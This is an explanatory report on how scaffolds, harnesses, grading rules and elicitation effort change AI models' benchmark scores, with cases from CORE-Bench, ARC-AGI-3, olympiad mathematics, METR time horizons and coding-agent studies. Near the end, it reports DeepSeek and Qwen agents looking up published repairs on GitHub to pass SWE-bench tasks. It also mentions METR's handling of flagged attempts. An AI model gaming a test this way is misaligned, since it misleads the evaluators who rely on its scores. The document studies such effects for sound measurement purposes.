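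AISLE replies to the critics that a well-designed scaffold isolates the relevant code by itself. If so, the isolation is legitimate help, provided the scaffold contains no information about where the flaw is and also gives the model all the harmless code, where it may raise false alarms. AISLE later reported finding the FreeBSD flaw this way with cheap models, but did not claim the same for the OpenBSD flaw. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a test of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with a standard procedure for reviewing code in chunks, and concludes that the capabilities were already available in public models.

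All these companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic sells the model, while AISLE and Vidoc benefit if customers believe the system around a model matters more. Semgrep sells a scaffold too, and benefits if models look unreliable without one. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos ranked 15th of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws of one type that it found. But Semgrep marked Mythos's answers by a different method, and used Mythos in a product that looks for many types of flaw at once.

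Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models equal, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

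Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

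Reporting fewer false flaws would be a valuable advantage, because checking is slow. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 90.8% of those to be real. A cheaper model might have listed as many real flaws among far more false ones, which would be much less useful to a team with limited time to check them.

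In AISLE's tests, several cheap models recognised at least the simpler flaw when someone pointed them to the code. Anthropic's claim for Mythos Preview was closer to finding such a flaw in a whole operating system at an acceptable cost, and the tests do not show that the cheap models could have done that.

### Should help designed for one test count?

The ARC Prize Foundation has argued that a score achieved with a special scaffold should not count as the model's own. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles problems that nobody has prepared it for. A score achieved with a scaffold full of human advice about the games would partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote the advice. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the official rules therefore gave every model the same short instructions, no tools and no special scaffold. Claude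 Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%.

The foundation had also hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of the public games, then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one. On another game it scored 0% both ways. The foundation concludes that such scaffolds are no use for measuring general progress because they fail on unfamiliar games. But the 97.1% score shows that the model could see the grid and carry out a good strategy once it had one. The higher score is therefore the better measure of what a determined user could get the model to do in that game.

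OpenAI had a different objection to the official results. The official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but the foundation's argument against specially designed help doesn't apply to these settings, because they contain no advice about the games and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products.

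The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal, is the same for every company's model, and lets the model keep notes. The Provider Adapter harness adds memory features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both on a private set of games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
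|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the developer's memory features, GPT-6 Astra did better with no extra reasoning than it did at maximum effort without them, and it cost less at every level. The low scores in the standard set-up therefore don't show that the model needed more computing. The standard column compares models under identical conditions, and the other is closer to what a customer would get, so neither is the "true" score. Stating the budget matters too, because every run in the table cost more than the $10,000 per-run cap in ARC Prize's testing policy.

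Mixing the two columns produces false comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. On that harness GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, still 55 points ahead of the older model, but not 92.

No set-up is completely neutral. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes, a scaffold can present the same game as an image, a grid of symbols, a summary of the objects or a list of changes since the last move, and the benchmark does not specify which. The model's work is also harder to separate from human help when AI systems write the scaffolds. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3 from scaffolds that improved automatically, without a person supplying the strategy.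 But the agent could keep revising its approach to a game in response to its scores until the budget ran out, whereas the foundation wants to know how a player does the first time it plays a game.

### Choosing the best results afterwards

A best score can also mislead when someone picked it with hindsight. In June 2026, researchers calculated how well 21 language models could do on 16 benchmarks if a perfect judge chose which model should answer each question. This would cut the error rate by 54% at the same cost as the best single model on each benchmark. The reduction would be 82% if the judge could also choose among repeated answers from the same model.

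Such a judge needs to know which answers are right, so these figures are an upper limit on what a real system could achieve by sending each question to the most suitable model. Some of the apparent gain from choosing the best result is also luck. If 21 models guess at random on a question with two possible answers, at least one will almost certainly be right. Luck also affects scores on whole benchmarks. If 20 equally good models have scores that vary independently by about 2 points, the highest score will on average be nearly 4 points above their true level. The researchers corrected for this inflation, so their figures are more trustworthy than a simple maximum. But the figures still assume a judge that knows the right answers, and they apply to the 21 models as a group, so they can't show that any one model was ahead when its developer released it.

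### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model that solves a problem on its best attempt may fail on most of the others. A model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in four independent attempts 99.8% of the time, but in all four only 41% of the time (0.8^4). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of performance on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, to also test whether a model's success carries over to a slightly different question.

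Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five reached 100% when they had four tries and any success counted. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every try and every variant in a group. Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so these failure rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary easy questions.

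The right measure depends on what happens to the failures. Someone searching for a mathematical proof can discard 99 bad attempts if a program can verify the hundredth. A company that lets a model handle payments unattended can't discard the failures, so a model that is right four times out of five may be unusable. The choice of measure can also determine whether two models appear equally capable. In a selection of 12 large and small models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all scored between 98.5% and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to be right every time, their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

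## Released models that later scored far above their first results

Few sharp rises in a released model's score are fully documented, and in even fewer cases did anyone re-test the competing models. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the CORE-Bench Hard benchmark. Within nine days of release, its score rose from 42% to 78% with a different scaffold, and then to 95% after the testers corrected their grading.

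### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. According to Trilogy AI's *[News Brief] Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5*, the company called it the world's best model for coding, agents and computer use. Independent results were more mixed. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Opus 4.5 a score of 70 on its composite index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 73. Opus 4.5 came first on a set of hard command-line tasks.

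CORE-Bench tests whether an AI agent can reproduce results from published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. In each of the 45 tasks in the Hard version, the agent receives a paper's code and has to install the software the code needs, run the code, and answer questions about the output. A team at Princeton University runs the benchmark as part of its Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs models from different companies with the same scaffold so that people can compare them. The standard scaffold for this benchmark is CORE-Agent.

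In late November, the Princeton team reported that Opus 4.5 had completed 19 tasks (42%) in CORE-Agent, while the older Claude Opus 4.1 had completed 23 (51%). A difference of four tasks could easily be chance, and HAL's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists 42% as the best score for both models with a larger reasoning allowance. Still, the new model looked no better than the one it replaced. HAL's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* also lists a score of 33% in a general-purpose scaffold.

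Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and sent the results to Princeton. Kapoor (2025) reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the Princeton team spent three days checking them before announcing on 3 December that Opus 4.5 had completed 35 tasks, or 78%. The run cost $87, compared with $169 in CORE-Agent, so a larger budget does not explain the improvement.

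| Model | CORE-Agent (best run) | Claude Code | Change in points | Change in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 | +16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 | −4 |

Among these four models, Opus 4.1 dropped from first to last, and Opus 4.5 rose from third to first. Each score comes from a single run, and the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 10 points. Only the change for Opus 4.5 is clearly too large to be due to chance.

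The rise from 78% to 95% came from corrections to the benchmark, not from the scaffold. Carlini had also noticed that the benchmark was marking some correct answers as wrong. When the Princeton team built it, they ran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within a statistical range around their own results. If the code gave the same number each time, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Some other questions were ambiguous. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and accepted them all. They dropped a ninth task because it needed a dataset that was no longer online. That left 42 correct answers out of 44. This is only seven more than the original 35, so one of the eight had presumably passed before.

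Of the 23 tasks that Opus 4.5 gained, 16 came with the new scaffold and seven with the new marking. The leaderboard shows a hand-corrected score only for this run, so its 95% and Opus 4.1's 51% were marked differently. But the corrections can't account for the whole gap. If Opus 4.1 had lost all eight tasks in its CORE-Agent run to faulty marking, its corrected score would be 31 out of 44, or 70%. On the same assumption, Opus 4.5's first run would rise to 61%.

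Marking errors like these tend to affect strong models most. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few of their answers were good enough to expose the errors. Opus 4.5 often reached a correct result by a route the team hadn't expected, and the automatic marker rejected it. Such errors can therefore make the best models look closer together than they are, even when they all use the same scaffold.

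Kapoor writes that the team is unsure why Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 so much, and offers two hypotheses. The Claude 4.5 models may be better tuned to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's low-level instructions, which worked well for weaker models, may get in the way of stronger ones. The first doesn't explain why Sonnet 4, which is older than the 4.5 series, also did better in Claude Code, and the second doesn't explain why the more capable Opus 4.1 did worse there. But both changes are small enough to be chance, so they don't rule out either hypothesis.

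Under either hypothesis, competing models might have improved too. Gemini 3 Pro's best score on the leaderboard was 40%, one task behind Opus 4.5's first result. If CORE-Agent's instructions hold back strong models, they may have held back Gemini 3 Pro. If models do best in scaffolds that their developers tuned them for, a fair comparison would require running Google's and OpenAI's models in their own companies' scaffolds. HAL's page on the Claude Code scaffold lists only four models, all Anthropic's, and the leaderboard has no result for GPT-5.1. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro began at parity, and Opus 4.5 then gained 16 tasks, but Gemini 3 Pro had no comparable rerun. The new results reverse a ranking among Anthropic's own models. Opus 4.5 may also have been well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, but these runs can't establish that.

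A third party produced the first score for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The score was low even though customers could already use the model in a better scaffold, Claude Code, from the day of its release. Outside testers rarely have time to find the best set-up for every model. When METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, it spent about one working day per model on elicitation, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It warned that the models might perform much better with other scaffolds.

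### Gemini 2.5 Pro on olympiad problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students with six problems, and full marks require a complete proof. After the 2025 contest, the MathArena project tested leading models on the problems. Each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and chose the most promising one for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6% of the marks, xAI's Grok-4 21.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released after the contest, 38.1%.

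In July 2025, the same month as the contest, two outside researchers published a method that raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's result to five problems out of six without tools, web search or a second model (Huang and Yang, 2025, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*). Gemini first writes a proof, then reviews and improves it. It can spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning per request and nearly always used them all on the first draft, so the second pass gives it more tokens to reason with. Another prompt then tells Gemini to act as a strict marker and list every error and gap. Gemini revises the proof, and the cycle repeats. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes five checks in full, and rejects it if serious errors persist.

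In the first versions of the work, Huang and Yang suggested that the model use mathematical induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. They later removed both hints, changed nothing else, and still got correct solutions, though these took more computing. The hints had therefore saved attempts, but the model could find the same approaches without them. It is unclear how much computing the result needed, because Huang and Yang write only that they ran the procedure "some number of times".

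In October 2025 Huang and Yang added results for Grok-4 and GPT-5. In the same pipeline, both solved the same five problems as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three failed on Problem 6. The 17-point spread in the original scores disappeared, and Grok-4, which had started lowest, gained the most. The models may still have differed in ability, since identical results can't separate them, and GPT-5 may have seen the problems in training. But the results give no sign that Gemini had more untapped ability than the others, even though its result alone might have suggested it had been far ahead of Grok-4.

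The size of the gain also depends heavily on the problems. MathArena ran the published code on a 2025 contest for university students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%. That would have moved it from 92nd to third among 434 human participants. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested the pipeline on 60 other proof problems, graded by human experts, and found much smaller gains.

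| Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | In the pipeline | Gain in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 (6 problems) | 31.6% (best of 32) | 85.7% | +54.1 | Huang and Yang |
| University contest, 2025 | 57.7% | 94.5% | +36.8 | MathArena, in Huang and Yang |
| Basic set (30) | 55.2% | 69.5% | +14.3 | Luong and colleagues |
| Advanced set: US olympiad, 2025 (6) | 33.3% | 52.4% | +19.1 | Luong and colleagues |
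| Advanced set: altered IMO 2024 problems (6) | 7.1% | 19.1% | +12.0 | Luong and colleagues |
| Advanced set: newly written problems (18) | 15.9% | 17.5% | +1.6 | Luong and colleagues |

The 85.7% is Huang and Yang's own figure. Five full solutions alone would earn 83.3%.

On the 18 newly written problems, the pipeline gained two marks out of 126. One likely reason is that checking and revising can fix mistakes in a proof that has the right idea, but can't supply a missing idea. Gemini's attempt at Problem 6 of the IMO failed this way because the whole proof rested on a false premise. Effort may also matter if Huang and Yang allowed more attempts per problem. Luong and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which had its own olympiad system, Gemini Deep Think, to promote. That system scored 65.7% on the advanced set, against 24.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the pipeline.

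Gemini 2.5 Pro's IMO scores are the most impressive of these results and the least typical. The other results suggest that the model could often fix its own mistakes on problems within its reach. This is a narrower skill than the large hidden ability to write proofs that the IMO scores alone would suggest.

### METR's test of o1-preview

In METR's 2024 evaluation of o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, scores rose before the public release. METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and the model itself on 3 September, and tested until 9 September. OpenAI (2024) summarises the results in the system card, the safety document it published on 12 September.

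METR tested o1-preview on computer tasks that take many steps. In a basic scaffold, it did worse than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model on these tasks. o1-preview made sensible plans and wrote good code in a single step, but struggled to use tools and to respond when something went wrong. METR then adapted the scaffold to these strengths by having o1-preview advise other models and having the agent choose among several options at each step. The new agent performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the basic scaffold. The system card gives this comparison as a chart and in words, without exact scores.

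METR also tried the changes on other models, a comparison the CORE-Bench case lacks, and found smaller and mixed effects. This suggests that the basic scaffold had understated o1-preview's ability more than its rivals', and that the first ranking was partly due to the set-up. But METR had designed the changes around o1-preview. A scaffold designed around Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have raised Claude's score too, so the final comparison still didn't reflect equal effort on both models. The agent also combined o1-preview with other models, and those models contributed to the score.

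o1-preview finished the evaluation level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but METR thought the model could do better. Only a small proportion of its remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limitations, and METR expected more compute or a little fine-tuning to improve its performance. METR could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's abilities in the time it had. The system card included these caveats on the day of release, so its readers knew then that the parity was provisional.

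The same document reports a rise that came from a change in the model, not from better elicitation. A near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of a set of high-school-level hacking challenges, and the final version solved 43.0%. Both versions have the same name, so someone comparing an early score with a later one could easily mistake an improvement in the model for an improvement in testing.

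### Cases from 2026

The closest parallel from 2026 is GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on ARC-AGI-3, which again compares only runs of one company's model.

Scoring rules produced a far larger spread of results for the same model. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR's standard method, which counts attempts with certain flagged behaviour as failures, put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Only the treatment of the flagged attempts differed, though someone who saw just the lowest and highest figures might infer that better testing had revealed 24 times the ability. METR considered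 none of the three figures robust, and judged from other benchmark results that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

In the autumn of 2026 users also found abilities that no launch score had covered. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that people solved dozens of historical ciphers with general-purpose models. Carter Church, an AI engineer who needed to learn very little about codebreaking, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours to decipher the letter's two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Church then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the solution. Tomokiyo said in October that people had used AI to solve most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September.

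These cases are weaker evidence of a gap between early and later performance because they have no first score to compare. They also involved little elicitation. Tyson (2026), in *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours*, reports that Church gave the model one image and one prompt. No one had thought to ask before. Ciphers suit this kind of discovery because a wrong solution usually produces nonsense, so a user with no training can often tell when the model has succeeded.

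A cipher's age also doesn't show that solving it required a model ahead of all others. Church points out that historians have more important problems and that ciphers like this one often go unattended. Some may have stayed unsolved for two centuries because few people tried to solve them. GPT-6 Astra was also not the only model to solve ciphers, since other users solved some with Anthropic's models. Finding out which model was ahead, and by how much, would require testing each model, including older models, on the same ciphers and recording the failures as well as the successes.

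### Why striking cases are a poor guide to typical gains

People know about most of these cases because the results were surprising. A new scaffold that raises a leading model's score from 42% to 78% leads to a public announcement, but one that raises it to 44% probably goes unpublished. The average gain across published cases will therefore be larger than the average across all attempts to improve a model's score, and nobody knows how many attempts failed.

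The CORE-Bench results show this on a small scale because HAL published all four runs in Claude Code. The headline gain was 36 points, but the average change across the four models was 14, and one model's score fell. The olympiad pipeline's best-known gain was 54 points, and its smallest gain on another set of problems was less than 2.

Opus 4.5 showed no such jump when METR measured it again. According to the LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, METR added tasks and changed its testing software in January 2026, and its estimate of the model's time horizon rose 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR's updated trend has the time horizon of leading models doubling every 131 days, so the increase equals about 19 days of progress. METR was not searching for the best scaffold for Opus 4.5, so the result doesn't contradict the one from CORE-Bench. The two results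 show that a new set-up can raise a model's score by 36 points on one benchmark, while a different set-up barely changes its result on another.

The models that get re-tested are not a random sample either. Carlini worked for the company that had made both the model and the better scaffold. Developers have much more reason to investigate a disappointing score for their own model than for a competitor's, and users experiment most with popular models.

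Selection can hide large gains as well. When a developer tunes its scaffold before publishing, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the launch score already includes the improvement and no later jump appears. A neglected model may keep a low score permanently because nobody looks for a better set-up. The known cases show that a model's first score can be less than half of what it could already achieve. To estimate how often that happens, researchers would have to choose the models and scaffolds in advance, run every combination and publish all the results.

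## What controlled comparisons of scaffolds find

Several research teams ran experiments close to this in 2026. They tested combinations of models, tasks and scaffolds, and published unremarkable results as well as striking ones. Replacing one working scaffold with another usually changed a current model's score by less than 10 points, and sometimes the change was no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same test. In a few combinations, the score changed by more than 20 points.

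### Developers' own scaffolds against general ones

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, so their models might do much better there than in a plain scaffold. In February 2026 METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. METR usually tests models in one of two general scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a basic loop in which the model acts and reads the result. Triframe, which METR first developed for o1-preview, has copies of the model give advice, propose actions and rate the proposals before each step. METR already had results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

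METR compared the scaffolds' time horizons, which it calculates from more than a hundred software tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A different choice of tasks might have produced a different winner, and bootstrap samples give an idea of how easily. To make each sample, a computer draws at random from the real results until it has as many as the original experiment. It puts each result back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and others not at all. The computer then recalculates both time horizons and records which scaffold won.

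Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what two equally good scaffolds would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Triframe may be better, but the difference is not significant by the usual standard, which requires one side to win about 97.5% of the samples.

A token budget that was too small could have hidden an advantage for Claude Code. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens, and its results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by that point. METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

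METR names other limitations. The model GPT-5-Codex might suit Codex much better than GPT-5 does, though METR doubts that using it would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would equal about four months of progress on METR's trend for leading models. The software that connected Claude Code and Codex to the tests was also rough, and METR thinks that small changes, such as telling the model not to give up early, could improve results moderately. People mostly use these products interactively, but in the tests the model works alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, even though no user was present.

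Opus 4.5 gained 36 points on CORE-Bench when it moved from the original scaffold to Claude Code. METR's result suggests that Claude Code does not generally improve the model's work, and that much of the gain came from leaving a scaffold that suited it poorly.

### A 28-point spread on general-assistant tasks

Starace found much larger differences on GAIA, whose questions can require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace published the hypotheses before collecting the data, then ran each of five models in three scaffolds on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct. Another had the model plan, act and rate its own work, repeating the cycle if the rating was poor. The third had the model write a complete plan without tools, then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

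Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest spread, 28 points on Level 2, but a software fault makes that figure uncertain. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the company's own software library could not read, which ended 43 of Opus 4.7's 258 runs in the plan-act-rate scaffold and 53 in the plan-first scaffold, but none in ReAct. Counting those runs as failures penalises the two planning scaffolds for something unrelated to their design. Excluding them may remove runs on harder questions than average, because the fault tended to occur after the software had cleared older material from a long conversation. The true spread probably lies between the figure that counts those runs as failures and the figure that excludes them.

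The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that the model operated page by page, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. The last column below compares only the two scaffolds with identical tools, using Starace's counts of correct answers.

| Model (Level 2) | Spread over three scaffolds, faulty runs counted as failures | Spread over three scaffolds, faulty runs removed | Difference between the two scaffolds with the same tools, faulty runs removed |
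|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Opus 4.7 scored almost the same in the two scaffolds that had the same tools. Nearly all of its 28-point difference is therefore between ReAct and those two, and that gap may reflect the search tool as much as the planning.

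Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The prediction failed, because Opus 4.7 had the largest spread on Level 2 after the faulty runs were excluded. But that result depends on comparisons with ReAct, which had different tools. In the last column, the three Claude models follow the predicted order, from 26 points for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. The experiment clearly shows that models respond differently to a change of set-up, but it is much weaker evidence that strong models gain more from better planning.

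Starace had also planned to leave the models' reasoning modes on, but turned them all off to control costs. A scaffold that makes a model plan first may provide some of the benefit of reasoning, so the results may not apply to these models as most people use them.

### Coding scaffolds, and how much is chance

Coding studies have mostly found small differences in scores and large ones in cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds, running each combination once on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The 95% interval for that 8-point difference runs from 0 to 18 points, so the study can't rule out a fairly large effect. Vats and Golev also gave all three scaffolds almost the same instructions,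 which removed one of the ways scaffolds normally differ.

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although the two took similar numbers of turns. Part of the difference may come from how the programs count tokens. Goose's figure for Qwen works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is very low for an agent that normally sends the whole conversation back to the model every turn. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes.

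*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent, and found no significant upward trend in scores. Each release ran twice on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, always with the same model (Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct). The share solved ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the earliest releases reached 39%. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest.

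Much of the 16-point range could be chance. The two runs of a release had different outcomes on about 12% of tasks, and with that much variation, 35 equally good releases would typically spread over about 10 points. The study covers one scaffold and one model, and it begins with a version that already worked, so it measures the value of refining a scaffold rather than having one.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured chance variation by repeating unchanged tests. They ran seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal scaffold mini-SWE-agent. A typical rerun changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 problems in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and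 38 in OpenCode.

Small test sets often miss real differences between scaffolds. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a true difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a difference of 5 points would be significant four times in five. They ran four of the models on this larger set, and in eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

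The largest exception on that set was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 70% in OpenCode and 78% to 79% in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when a response reaches its length limit. 34 runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. On the 45 hard problems, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, but the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

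Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code. The model solved 34 of the 45 problems, compared with 35 or 36 in the current release, and the old release cost less than half as much to run. The old release did not even turn on extended reasoning by default. A year of work on the scaffold therefore made little measurable difference on this benchmark.

In early runs with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published repair on GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts. Of the scored attempts that did so, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded these results and cut off internet access. When a benchmark's answers are public, a scaffold that adds web search can raise a model's score a lot without revealing any hidden programming ability.

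### Why the results differ

Other studies from 2026 found spreads closer to Starace's. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four general scaffolds on three benchmarks, and also tested Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in OpenHands, 49% in Claude Code and 30% in a minimal scaffold called PI. The difference between the best and worst is 17 tasks, too many to attribute to chance. GPT-6 Astra did best in PI, with 60%.

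The quality of the weaker scaffold explains some of the large spreads. PI's command line has no default time limit, and Li and colleagues found 34 runs on two benchmarks stuck on a final command that never finished. This affected GPT-6 Astra less because it usually set its own time limits. OpenHands stops a run after several identical failed actions. This ended 48 runs by Kimi K3, which kept leaving out a required part of an editing command. These failures resemble the ones METR calls spurious, since a small change to the scaffold could remove many of them. In *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), nine of ten models varied by only 5 to 9.5 points across seven scaffolds, while the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65 in OpenCode and 26 in Goose.

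METR, by contrast, compared specialised scaffolds with general ones that it had already refined. How much a product like Codex appears to help can depend on the scaffold it is compared with. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that on a public leaderboard for command-line tasks, GPT-5 scored 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and 49.6% in Codex. Different teams may have submitted those results under different conditions, but Codex could have a 16-point advantage over a minimal scaffold and still have none over Triframe.

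The scaffold's effect also depends on the task. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5's scores varied by 27 points across scaffolds on the hard command-line tasks, but by only about 11 on each of the other two benchmarks. The easier problems in Liu and Han's study left little room for scaffolds to differ, because Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of them.

Training with a particular scaffold can make a model dependent on it. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another. Something similar may affect commercial models. On long tasks that mix languages, *PolyWorkBench* (2026) reports scores of 92.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point across four scaffolds. But models don't always do best in their developer's own scaffold.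 Claude Opus 5 did better in OpenHands than in Claude Code on the hard command-line tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did better outside Codex on all three of Li and colleagues' benchmarks.

The effect of reasoning settings also depends on the scaffold. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose slightly in the other two scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent had the highest score of the three with reasoning on, and turning reasoning off brought their scores closer together. So Starace's spreads might grow rather than shrink if the models could reason.

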